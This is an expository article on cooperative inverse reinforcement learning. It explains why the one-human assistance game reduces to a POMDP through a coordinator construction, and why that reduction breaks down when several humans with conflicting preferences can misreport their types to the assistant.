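# Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning stops reducing to a POMDP when humans disagree

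## The game between one human and one assistant

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an artificial assistant that works for one human and does not initially know what that human wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human and a "robot", both scored by the human's preferences. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour, assuming she acts as if nobody were learning from her. In CIRL, she knows about the assistant and can act to teach it. Because the two players share one score, some joint plan is best for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding this plan amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a type of planning problem for a single agent.

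The reduction to a POMDP fails when several humans want different things, because a single planner needs a single score to maximise and the humans don't agree on one. The assistant pursues some combined measure of everyone's good while each human pursues her own, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative" (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, 2020), and a human may gain by misrepresenting her preferences.

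Both the reduction to a POMDP and its failure concern how a few standard models relate to each other. These models differ in how many agents act, what each agent is rewarded for, and what each can observe.

### The standard models

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent acting step by step in a world it can see. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Earlier history affects the next state only through the present one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the example of a corridor with three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, and entering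 the last cell gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the value V of the middle cell (the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on) satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976.

A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of what it has seen and done. In an MDP, the agent can act optimally by looking only at the current state. In the corridor, for example, the best policy is "always step right."

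A POMDP hides part of the state. The agent gets observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and has to act on those. Suppose an object lies in one of two rooms and a sensor names the correct room 85 percent of the time. The agent then holds a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, and revises it by Bayes' rule: multiply the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. From an even start, one reading of "left" gives

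0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85,

and another raises the belief to about 0.97. A policy for this problem might be to keep reading until one room has a probability above 0.9 and then search it. The belief retains everything in the agent's history that bears on the future, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The price is a continuum of states where there had been two.

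In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents act on their own observations and all receive the same reward. Garrido-Merchán's example has two rescuers and two doors, one of which hides a victim. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and must choose a door without consulting the other. They score 10 if both find the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, both should follow their signals, for an average score of 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so they do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0. A rescuer can't plan using only her belief about the doors, because her best choice also depends on what her partner will do, and therefore on a signal she hasn't seen.

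In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own reward function instead of a shared one. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) treat this as the general model in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. It becomes a Dec-POMDP when the reward functions are identical and a POMDP when there is only one agent. They tested their algorithm on two network nodes that share a channel. If both nodes send at once, the messages collide, and each node gets only a noisy indication of whether a message went through. The nodes received a joint reward of 1 for every delivered message, which makes the problem a Dec-POMDP. If each node were rewarded only for its own messages, the problem would become a game with differing payoffs.

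The models form a grid:

| | One agent | Several agents, one shared payoff | Several agents, payoffs that may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every agent sees the state** | MDP | Multi-agent MDP | Stochastic game |
| **Part of the state may be hidden** | POMDP | Dec-POMDP | Partially observable stochastic game |

Each model is a special case of those to its right and of the one below it. The definition of a solution changes in the last column, where the agents' payoffs differ. In the earlier columns, each set of policies has one value, the expected total of discounted rewards, and a solution is a set with the highest value. In the last column, each set has a separate value for each agent, and the agents may rank the sets differently.

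Game theory's usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the textbook game "battle of the sexes", two people choose separately between the opera and a football match. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at the opera, 1 and 2 if they meet at the football match, and nothing if they go to different events. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each person goes to their preferred event with probability 2/3, so they often miss each other and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. We can therefore know that play has reached an equilibrium and still know little about how well anyone does.

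Equilibrium is a weaker condition than optimality, even when the agents share a payoff. An optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, because an agent who gained by deviating from it would raise the shared payoff above its maximum. But an equilibrium can be suboptimal. Suppose two agents each receive 100 if they both choose B, 0 if they both choose A, and −10 if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because an agent who switched to B alone would lower the payoff to −10, even though both agents would be better off if they switched together.

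### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S is the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the superscript R stands for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state s′ given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible types. A type θ is the private parameter that fixes the human's reward function.
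- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, the same number for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, a distribution over the starting state and the type that both players know.
- γ is the discount factor.

A type can encode almost any goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that in a programming task, the type could be the set of tests the finished code should pass.

The starting state and the human's type θ are drawn from P₀. The human sees θ, the assistant does not, and θ stays fixed throughout the game. At every step, both players see the present state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and T determines the next state. The reward counts towards the assistant's score, but in the 2016 definition the assistant's policy is a function of past states and actions and not of past rewards, which might otherwise let it work out θ. The human's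 policy is a function of the same history and of θ, which is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

An example from the 2016 paper shows the consequence. The human needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely at first. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. (The definition has simultaneous moves, but it also covers turn-taking, because the assistant's action can have no effect in the first round and the human's can have none in the second.) Suppose θ = 0.49. If the human considered only her own round, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an assistant that infers from two staples that she prefers staples will make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If it infers from one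 of each that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 in her own round and gains her 4.1 in the assistant's.

The same arithmetic gives the best joint policy. Making one of each and then 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92 × (1 − θ), and making only paperclips is worth 92 × θ. The human should therefore make one of each when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The shared reward already gives her a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so neither needs a separate incentive.

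What the assistant should infer when the human makes one of each depends on her policy. A human who ignored the assistant would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5, whereas under the best joint policy she does so across the whole middle range of θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this dependence as a distinctive feature of such games. The assistant's belief after an action depends on the human's entire policy because that policy supplies the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. Unlike a sensor's error rate, which is fixed, the human's policy is chosen with the assistant's reaction in mind.

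Later work varies the order of play. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first at every step, and the assistant sees her move before it acts. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, reduce the game to a single exchange in which the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both collect the reward. They repeat this exchange many times, with a type that may change between rounds. Their assistant does see the reward after each round, but not what its other actions would have earned. They stress that coordination remains difficult even though the players' interests coincide, because every human action has to both earn reward and convey information.

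Researchers now often call all of these assistance games. *AssistanceZero* traces the idea to the CIRL paper and to 2014 work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal MDPs", where an assistant also has to guess a goal. But Fern and colleagues modelled the human as part of the environment, so the human has no policy to choose and therefore no incentive to teach.

A CIRL game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP. The human sees the full state, (s, θ), while the assistant sees only s. Because the human also sees everything the assistant sees, she can calculate the assistant's belief, which neither rescuer could do for the other. A multi-principal assistance game, which has several humans, each with their own reward function, belongs one column further right in the grid, among the partially observable stochastic games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already suggested extending CIRL to a group of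 humans with competing objectives.

### What it means to reduce one problem to another

A CIRL game reduces to a POMDP in the sense that a map between the policies of the two problems preserves their value, and therefore the set of solutions. Every pair of policies in the game must have a counterpart in the POMDP with the same expected reward, and every policy in the POMDP must have such a counterpart in the game. If the second condition failed, the POMDP might contain a policy worth more than anything the two players could achieve, and solving it would yield a plan they could not carry out. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) proved both directions for a broad family of shared-payoff problems by introducing an imagined coordinator, and the CIRL result rests on this construction.

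Garrido-Merchán distinguishes such an exact reduction from two relations that people easily confuse with it. In the first, two names refer to the same model, so no proof is needed. A Dec-POMDP and a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff, for example, are the same tuple. The second is a likeness that holds only under conditions that the general case violates. A learning agent that treats the other agents as part of its environment faces an MDP as long as their policies stay fixed. Once they start to adapt, its environment changes and the guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold. An exact reduction needs a theorem and usually makes the model larger, as when a POMDP with two hidden states becomes an MDP with a continuum of states.

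Even an exact reduction preserves only values, so it doesn't ensure that two separate agents will coordinate. Suppose two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. "Always send 0" and "always send 1" both work perfectly as conventions, and a single planner can pick either. But an agent trained on one convention scores 0 when paired with an agent trained on the other. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from "solving" a CIRL game. The optimal pair shows the best that the human and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her type. The reduction assumes that someone can program both of them to follow that pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "clearly infeasible in reality", since only the assistant can be programmed this way.

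## Why the one-human game can be solved as a POMDP

Dec-POMDPs in general are far harder to solve than POMDPs (they are NEXP-complete). A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP that nevertheless reduces to a POMDP, because it satisfies five premises:

1. Both players receive the same payoff.
2. The only private fact is the type θ, which never changes and which only the human knows.
3. Both players see every state and every action.
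4. Both players start from the same prior over states and types.
5. The players can agree on a pair of policies before the human learns θ, and neither gains by departing from an optimal pair.

Premises 1 to 4 are part of the definition of the game. Premise 5 adds the assumption that the players can agree in advance. The rest of premise 5, that the human has no reason to depart from the agreed policy once she knows θ, follows from the shared payoff. Suppose that some type with positive probability could do better by departing. The players could then have written that departure into the policy from the start and left the instructions for all other types unchanged. Their average payoff would have been higher, so the agreed pair would not have been optimal.

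### The coordinator

Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the players see and takes no action in the world. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, a table listing one action for every piece of private information the player might hold. The player looks up what it privately knows and takes the listed action.

Their smallest example has two players who each choose between two actions. Both see a public bit (0 or 1), and each also sees a private bit. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of public and private bit, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the public bit first, then chooses a table for each player that lists an action for each value of that player's private bit. Each table can be filled in 2² = 4 ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of tables. Comparing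 these pairs for both values of the public bit takes 2 × 16 = 32 comparisons instead of 256.

The shorter search finds the same optimum because a strategy is a collection of prescriptions. Fixing the public bit in a player's strategy leaves one prescription, a table from private bits to actions, and combining the tables for both values of the public bit recovers the complete strategy. Nayyar and colleagues proved that the same holds over many steps, with the coordinator issuing new prescriptions at each step, and that the coordinator's problem is then a POMDP.

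The coordinator does not have to exist. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013), an introduction to these methods, explains that the planning happens before the system starts running, so one planner can do all of it. Once the system is running, the coordinator's calculations use only information that every player has, so each player can do them itself and read off its own prescription without exchanging messages.

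In a CIRL game, the public information is the history of states and actions. The human's private information is θ, and the assistant has none. Her prescription is therefore a table δ with one action for each type, while the assistant's is a single action. The coordinator faces the following POMDP:

- The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the coordinator sees s.
- The coordinator's action is a pair (δ, aᴿ).
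- The human plays δ(θ), the next state follows with probability T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ), and θ stays the same.
- The coordinator observes the human's action and the next state.
- The reward is R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ).
- The starting belief is the common prior P₀.

Premise 1 makes the reward a single number. With two different payoffs, the coordinator would have two numbers and no rule for combining them. The starting belief depends on premise 4. If the players had different priors, they could calculate different values for the same pair of policies and disagree about which pair was best.

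When the human takes action a, the coordinator updates its belief by ruling out every type for which δ prescribes a different action and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose three types are equally likely, and δ prescribes left for types 1 and 2 and right for type 3. If the human goes left, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). The next state gives no further information about θ, because T depends on the actions and not on the type. The assistant has seen everything the coordinator has seen, so they hold the same belief.

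### What the reduction establishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. A game with 100 world states and 5 types becomes a POMDP with 500 hidden states. Each pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP with the same expected reward. The other direction, from the POMDP back to the game, follows from an equivalence that Nayyar and colleagues proved.

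The number stays this small because of premises 2 and 3. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator is also uncertain about what each player has privately observed, and the number of possible observation histories multiplies as play continues. Suppose the two rescuers from the previous section each received ten private signals before choosing a door. Each could have received any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. With two possible locations for the victim, the coordinator would have to consider 2 × 1,024 × 1,024 hidden states, about 2.1 million, and one more signal each would quadruple that number. In a CIRL game, longer play adds no hidden states, because θ is fixed and everything else is public.

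The theorem implies Corollary 1, which states that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depend only on these and θ itself. Neither player has to remember the rest of the history.

We could not have shown this by studying one player at a time. If the human's policy depended on something that happened ten steps ago, the assistant might need to remember it too to predict her. Nayyar and colleagues make the same point about their general result. The players can drop the history only if they do so together, and a coordinator who chooses for both can arrange that.

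### Too many prescriptions

The POMDP has few hidden states but many actions. The human's table has one row for each of the |Θ| types, and each row can hold any of her |Aᴴ| actions, so the coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations of a table and a robot action. If each player has three actions, there are 3² × 3 = 27 combinations with two types and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 with six.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the tables. Their method modifies value iteration, a standard algorithm that builds plans backwards from the last step. A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a rule v that names a follow-up plan v(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. For each plan, the algorithm stores a value α for every combination of state and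 type. It calculates these values with a Bellman update, an equation that expresses the value of a plan through the values of its follow-ups. The modified version is

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ) ].

The bracket contains the value the human can expect from an action, given her type and the assistant's planned response. Taking the maximum assumes that she chooses the best action. Malik and colleagues let the reward depend on the state alone, which moves R outside the maximum.

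The standard method would instead try every table δ. This is unnecessary because, once the assistant's plan is fixed, the human's action as type 1 doesn't affect the payoff when she is type 2. We can therefore find the best action for each type separately. With three actions and six types, this means evaluating 18 action-type pairs instead of 729 tables. The types still affect each other through the assistant's inferences, but the algorithm accounts for this when it compares the assistant's plans and selects the one with the highest average value under the starting belief.

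The step relies on the human knowing the full state, including θ, so that her best reply is well defined for each type. It also relies on the shared payoff, which makes her best action the one the coordinator would prescribe. The search now covers only the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions at each step, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds an optimal policy.

They tested the method on a cooking game. The human wants one of several meals, and the assistant doesn't know which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both score 1 if they end up with the right meal and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and the time needed to find the optimal policy was as follows:

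| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Additional ingredients slowed both methods much more than additional recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified problem is still a POMDP, and the assistant's plan has to specify a follow-up for every action the human could take. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning still too slow for an assistant to do while working with someone.

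### Why teaching pays

We can work through the modified update by hand in the office-supplies game from the previous section. Since θ can be any number between 0 and 1, the human has infinitely many possible tables. But the assistant has only three responses to each of the human's three actions, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. For each plan and each θ, we only have to compare three numbers to find the human's best action.

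In the best of the 27 plans, the robot makes 90 staples if the human made two staples, 50 of each if the human made one of each, and 90 paperclips if the human made two paperclips. This gives the joint policy from the previous section, in which the human makes one of each when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The pair earns about 69.27 on average over all values of θ.

These responses are also best for the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that once the assistant has nothing more to learn, it should maximise the average reward function under its belief. The reward here is linear in θ, so the assistant can act as if θ equalled its mean. After two staples, the assistant knows that θ lies between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22. Ninety staples are then worth about 70, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth about 20. After one of each, the mean is 0.5, so 50 of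 each are worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth 45. So neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

A human who ignored the assistant would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it was above. The assistant's best response would be to make 90 more of the same item, and the pair would earn 69 on average. Teaching raises that average by just 0.27 because the human changes her behaviour for only about 11 percent of the values of θ. Within that range, teaching adds 2.5 on average and as much as 5 at the centre.

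She can also teach too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes one of each whenever θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If she makes two staples, the assistant acts as if θ were 1/6, and it again does best to make the same items she did, in the same proportions. But this pair earns about 68.1 on average, less than with no teaching. At θ = 0.35, for example, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples would have led to 59.8.

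The benefit can be much larger in other tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then estimates the rewards with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method and takes over. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, they compared a human who heads for the highest reward with one who chooses her route to show the robot where the rewards are. Regret is the value the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true rewards. When the rewards depended on three features of the grid, average regret was 11.3 with the first human and 0.2 with the second. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3.

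In the cooking game, the human can teach the assistant by doing nothing. Soup takes one unit of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes, while a sandwich takes one of meat and two of bread. The assistant starts with meat. In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich waits. Preparing bread could leave the assistant unsure which meal she wants, since both need it, but the assistant can infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. If she were working alone, waiting would be a waste. In their tests with three ingredients, optimal pairs always produced the right meal. Pairs in which the human acted as if alone, and the assistant inferred her goal from that behaviour, failed up to half the time.

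### From an optimal pair to two separate players

The reduction finds the best pair of policies but doesn't ensure that both players follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how the players should choose when several pairs are optimal. They also left "equilibrium acquisition", the process by which two independent actors arrive at matching policies, for future research.

Mahajan and Mannan explain that when players take turns adopting the best reply to each other's current policy, they can settle on a suboptimal equilibrium, like the one in the previous section where both agents choose A. The reduction avoids this only because it optimizes both policies at once.

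Real humans also make mistakes. The modified update can allow for this by replacing the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. Malik and colleagues mainly use a Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). The higher the consistency parameter β, the more reliably she picks the best action. The human then no longer has to follow her half of an optimal pair, but the assistant needs to know how her choices depend on the values of her actions.

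Simulations suggest that the human's willingness to teach matters more than which model of her the assistant is trained on. In a cooking game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues trained assistants on four different models of the human and paired them with different simulated humans. Humans who taught got the right meal 94 percent of the time if they were rational and 91 percent if they were Boltzmann-rational. Humans who acted as if alone got it 70 and 41 percent of the time, respectively. Success rates varied less with the model used to train the assistant, ranging from 66 to 77 percent.

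Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual assistants, one designed for users who teach it and one designed for users who act as if alone. The participants knew which was which. Across all tasks, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the assistant designed for teaching did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, the participants were mostly technically trained, and each task lasted only two steps.

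Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have since identified a class of games in which a single round of best replies does reach an optimal pair. In their example, a human and an assistant have stacked two blocks and each have one left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, and either player can place either block. The human moves first.

If the assistant expects the human to act as if she were alone, it assumes that she must place her block at the side if she wants A, and that she is equally likely to choose the side or the top if she wants B. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under A as under B, and an assistant that began with probability b for A now gives it probability 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the assistant puts its own block on top and completes B. A human who wants A then can't get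 it with either move, because putting her block on top would suggest B.

Now suppose the human anticipates how this assistant will respond and allows for occasional errors. If she wants B, she has a slight reason to put her block on top, because this makes the assistant more certain of what to do. If she wants A, she still places it at the side. An assistant that expects this reasoning can infer from a block at the side that she wants A, however unlikely it thought A was beforehand, so the two players have reached a convention without discussing it.

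Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting pair is optimal under two conditions. Each type must have signalling actions that no other type would choose, and signalling must not reduce the reward compared with a game in which the assistant already knew θ. The first condition requires at least as many human actions as types. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, because the human has three actions for infinitely many types and gives up a little of her own output to teach. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational in the limit. When b is below 1/3, a human who wants B may have only a tiny preference for the top block, and someone with a realistic β could easily ignore it.

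Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the players learn a convention through repeated play instead. In their method, the human works out a good joint plan from the types she has had so far and plays her half of it. The assistant never sees the plan, so it learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions yields the most reward. It has time to learn because her algorithm rarely changes the plan. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

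The players still do better if they agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a change of plan. Their total shortfall against the 63 percent benchmark then grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, instead of with T^(3/4). After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a shortfall of 100 instead of 1,000. Both guarantees hold only if the human follows the prescribed learning algorithm.

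## What changes when several humans want different things

A multi-principal assistance game has one assistant and N humans, each with a private reward function. The assistant tries to maximise social welfare, a single number that combines the N rewards, while each human tries to maximise her own reward. Fickinger and colleagues proposed the model because many systems affect more than one person. A recommendation system or a self-driving car can't perfectly satisfy everyone when their preferences conflict.

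The new model has more humans than a CIRL game, and they may disagree. Only the disagreement prevents the reduction to a POMDP.

### The definition

The CIRL notation extends to N humans with few changes. Human i has a type θᵢ that only she knows. This type determines her reward Rᵢ(s, a; θᵢ), where a now lists the actions of all the humans and the assistant. The assistant's reward is W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is the social welfare function. The common prior covers the starting state and all N types. With one human and W(R₁) = R₁, this is the original CIRL game.

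Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the utilitarian welfare function, which adds up the rewards, but they also mention the egalitarian one, which takes the smallest. The choice affects how to set up the assistant's problem. Suppose Ann gets 1 today and 0 tomorrow, while Bob gets 0 today and 1 tomorrow. Adding up each day's minimum gives 0, but the minimum of their totals is 1. Fickinger and colleagues' first paper applies the welfare function to the rewards in each state, and their follow-up paper applies it to the totals over a whole trajectory. For the sum, both methods give the same answer, and the assistant receives its reward at each step, as a POMDP requires.

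The sum can also give some people priority. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which considers an agent acting for several principals who discount the future at different rates, notes that summed payoffs can represent any weighted sum if each person's reward is multiplied by their weight. From here on, welfare means the plain sum, and everyone has the same discount factor.

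The option with the highest total value across the humans may be nobody's favourite. In an example from the follow-up paper, three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one human and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option totals 0.8, and the other two total 0.6 each. An assistant that knew only each person's first choice would miss it. To find the best compromise, the assistant needs to know how much people like their second choices, and people may have reasons to understate that.

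Fickinger and colleagues analyse a version with two phases. Each human first demonstrates what she wants by acting in the world herself, and then the assistant acts alone. A human's utility is

U = α × (value to her of her own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value to her of what the assistant does),

where α is the weight she puts on the first phase. The humans may have no effect on each other while they demonstrate. They are still playing a game with each other, because the assistant learns from all the demonstrations and its later actions affect everyone.

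### Several humans who share one payoff

Suppose first that several humans want the same thing. For example, Ann and Bob want the same holiday and will enjoy it equally, but Ann knows which weeks she can take off work, and Bob knows how much they can spend. In general, N humans share a reward R(s, a; θ₁, …, θ_N), and each human i knows the type θᵢ.

The coordinator from the previous section can still plan for this group. Nayyar and colleagues proved their result for any number of players with private information, as long as the players share one payoff. Each human now gets a table of her own, and the hidden state is (s, θ₁, …, θ_N), so there are

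|S| × |Θ₁| × … × |Θ_N|

hidden states. The coordinator chooses among

|A₁|^|Θ₁| × … × |A_N|^|Θ_N| × |Aᴿ|

combinations of tables and an assistant action, where Aᵢ is the set of actions open to human i. With 100 world states, five types per human and three actions for every player, the numbers are:

| Humans | Hidden states | Coordinator's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 729 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 177,147 |
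| 3 | 12,500 | 43,046,721 |

The problem grows quickly with each additional human, but it remains a POMDP, and longer play still adds no hidden states. If the prior treats the humans' types as independent, the belief also stays simple, because an action by Ann rules out some of her types without changing the belief about Bob's. With three humans, the coordinator can store three lists of five probabilities instead of one list of 125.

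If the humans share a payoff, no one has a reason to depart from an optimal plan, because the argument for premise 5 works for any number of humans.

The group loses the shortcut that Malik and colleagues found for one human. Their modified update works only if the human is a "full information agent", meaning one who knows everything the reward depends on. Ann knows the state and her own type but not Bob's. An algorithm that picked her best action for every combination of state, her type and Bob's type would let her respond to Bob's type, which she can't see, and so would overstate what the group can achieve.

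The two rescuers from the first section show how large such an error can be. Garrido-Merchán calculates that a planner who saw both signals would score 6 on average. The rescuers can reach 5.36 with the small penalty and 0 with the large one.

If Ann instead takes the action that is best on average over Bob's types, her choice depends on the current belief about Bob and on the table he is following. Value iteration calculates values that have to hold for every possible belief, so it can't choose Ann's action in advance. The coordinator generally has to go back to comparing whole tables.

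### Which premises survive disagreement

Now let the humans have different rewards. The following table applies the five premises of the one-human result to both cases.

| Premise | Several humans, one payoff | Several humans, different payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All players receive the same payoff | Holds | Fails |
| 2. The only private fact is one human's fixed type | Each human has a fixed type; the reduction still works | Each human has a fixed type |
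| 3. Everyone sees all states and actions | Can hold | Can hold |
| 4. Everyone starts from the same prior | Can hold | Can hold |
| 5. The players can agree in advance, and nobody gains by departing from an optimal plan | Can hold | They may agree, but someone may gain by departing |

Disagreement removes the shared payoff by definition. It does not change what the players can see or what they believe at the start, so premises 2 to 4 are no harder to satisfy than before.

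The coordinator can replace the shared payoff with the welfare function W, and finding the plan with the highest expected welfare is then an ordinary POMDP. The difficulty is in carrying out the plan. Nayyar and colleagues describe the players in the coordinator's system as "passive", meaning that each looks up the prescribed action and takes it. This is a safe description of people who share a payoff, since none of them could do better by acting otherwise, but not of humans who each have their own reward.

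The proof of premise 5 fails at the same point, because it assumed that any gain from departing from the plan would also raise the shared payoff. When Ann has her own reward, a departure can help her and lower the sum of the rewards. Ann then has a reason to depart even though the players have a reason to leave that departure out of the plan.

### A holiday for Ann and Bob

The smallest example needs two humans, one private fact and one decision. An assistant books one trip for Ann and Bob, to the mountains, the sea or a lake. Ann likes the mountains best. With probability 0.6 she is flexible and would also enjoy the lake, and with probability 0.4 she is rigid and cares only for the mountains. Only Ann knows which she is. Everyone knows Bob's utilities and the two probabilities.

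| | Mountains | Sea | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, if flexible | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann, if rigid | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, if Ann is flexible | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Sum, if Ann is rigid | **3** | 2 | 2 |

Ann sends the assistant a message, "flexible" or "rigid", before it books a trip. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending one doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and binds nobody. The assistant then books the trip with the highest expected sum.

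A coordinator would tell Ann to report her type truthfully and tell the assistant to book the lake if she is flexible and the mountains if she is rigid. This plan is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

But a flexible Ann would not follow it, because she gets 2 at the lake if she tells the truth and 3 in the mountains if she claims to be rigid. A rigid Ann already says "rigid", so the assistant hears the same message from both types and learns nothing. If it went on trusting the message, it would always book the mountains, for a sum of 3. An assistant that expects the lie takes Ann's strategy into account using Bayes' rule, so its belief stays at the prior. It then compares the average sums: 3 for the mountains, 2 for the sea, and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for the lake, so it books the lake.

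Using messages more cleverly can't avoid this outcome. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns, after a message, to Ann being flexible. The lake is then worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and the mountains are worth 3. The assistant therefore books the lake if p is above 1/2 and the mountains if p is below 1/2, and it never books the sea. Both of Ann's types prefer the mountains, so in equilibrium both send only the messages most likely to make the assistant book them. All the messages she uses must then lead to the mountains with the same probability. The assistant's beliefs after these messages must average to the prior of 0.6, so at least one message leaves p at 0.6 or higher. The assistant books the lake after that message, so the probability of the mountains is zero after every message she uses, and the assistant always books the lake.

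The argument holds for any number of messages, including when Ann picks among them at random. It assumes that the assistant books whatever is best given its belief at the time and can't commit beforehand to a different rule. Under that assumption, the lake is the only equilibrium outcome, with a value of 3.2.

The three ways of playing divide the benefits very differently:

| | Ann's average | Bob's average | Sum |
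|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the coordinator's plan | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Ann always says "rigid" and the assistant trusts her | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Equilibrium: always the lake | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

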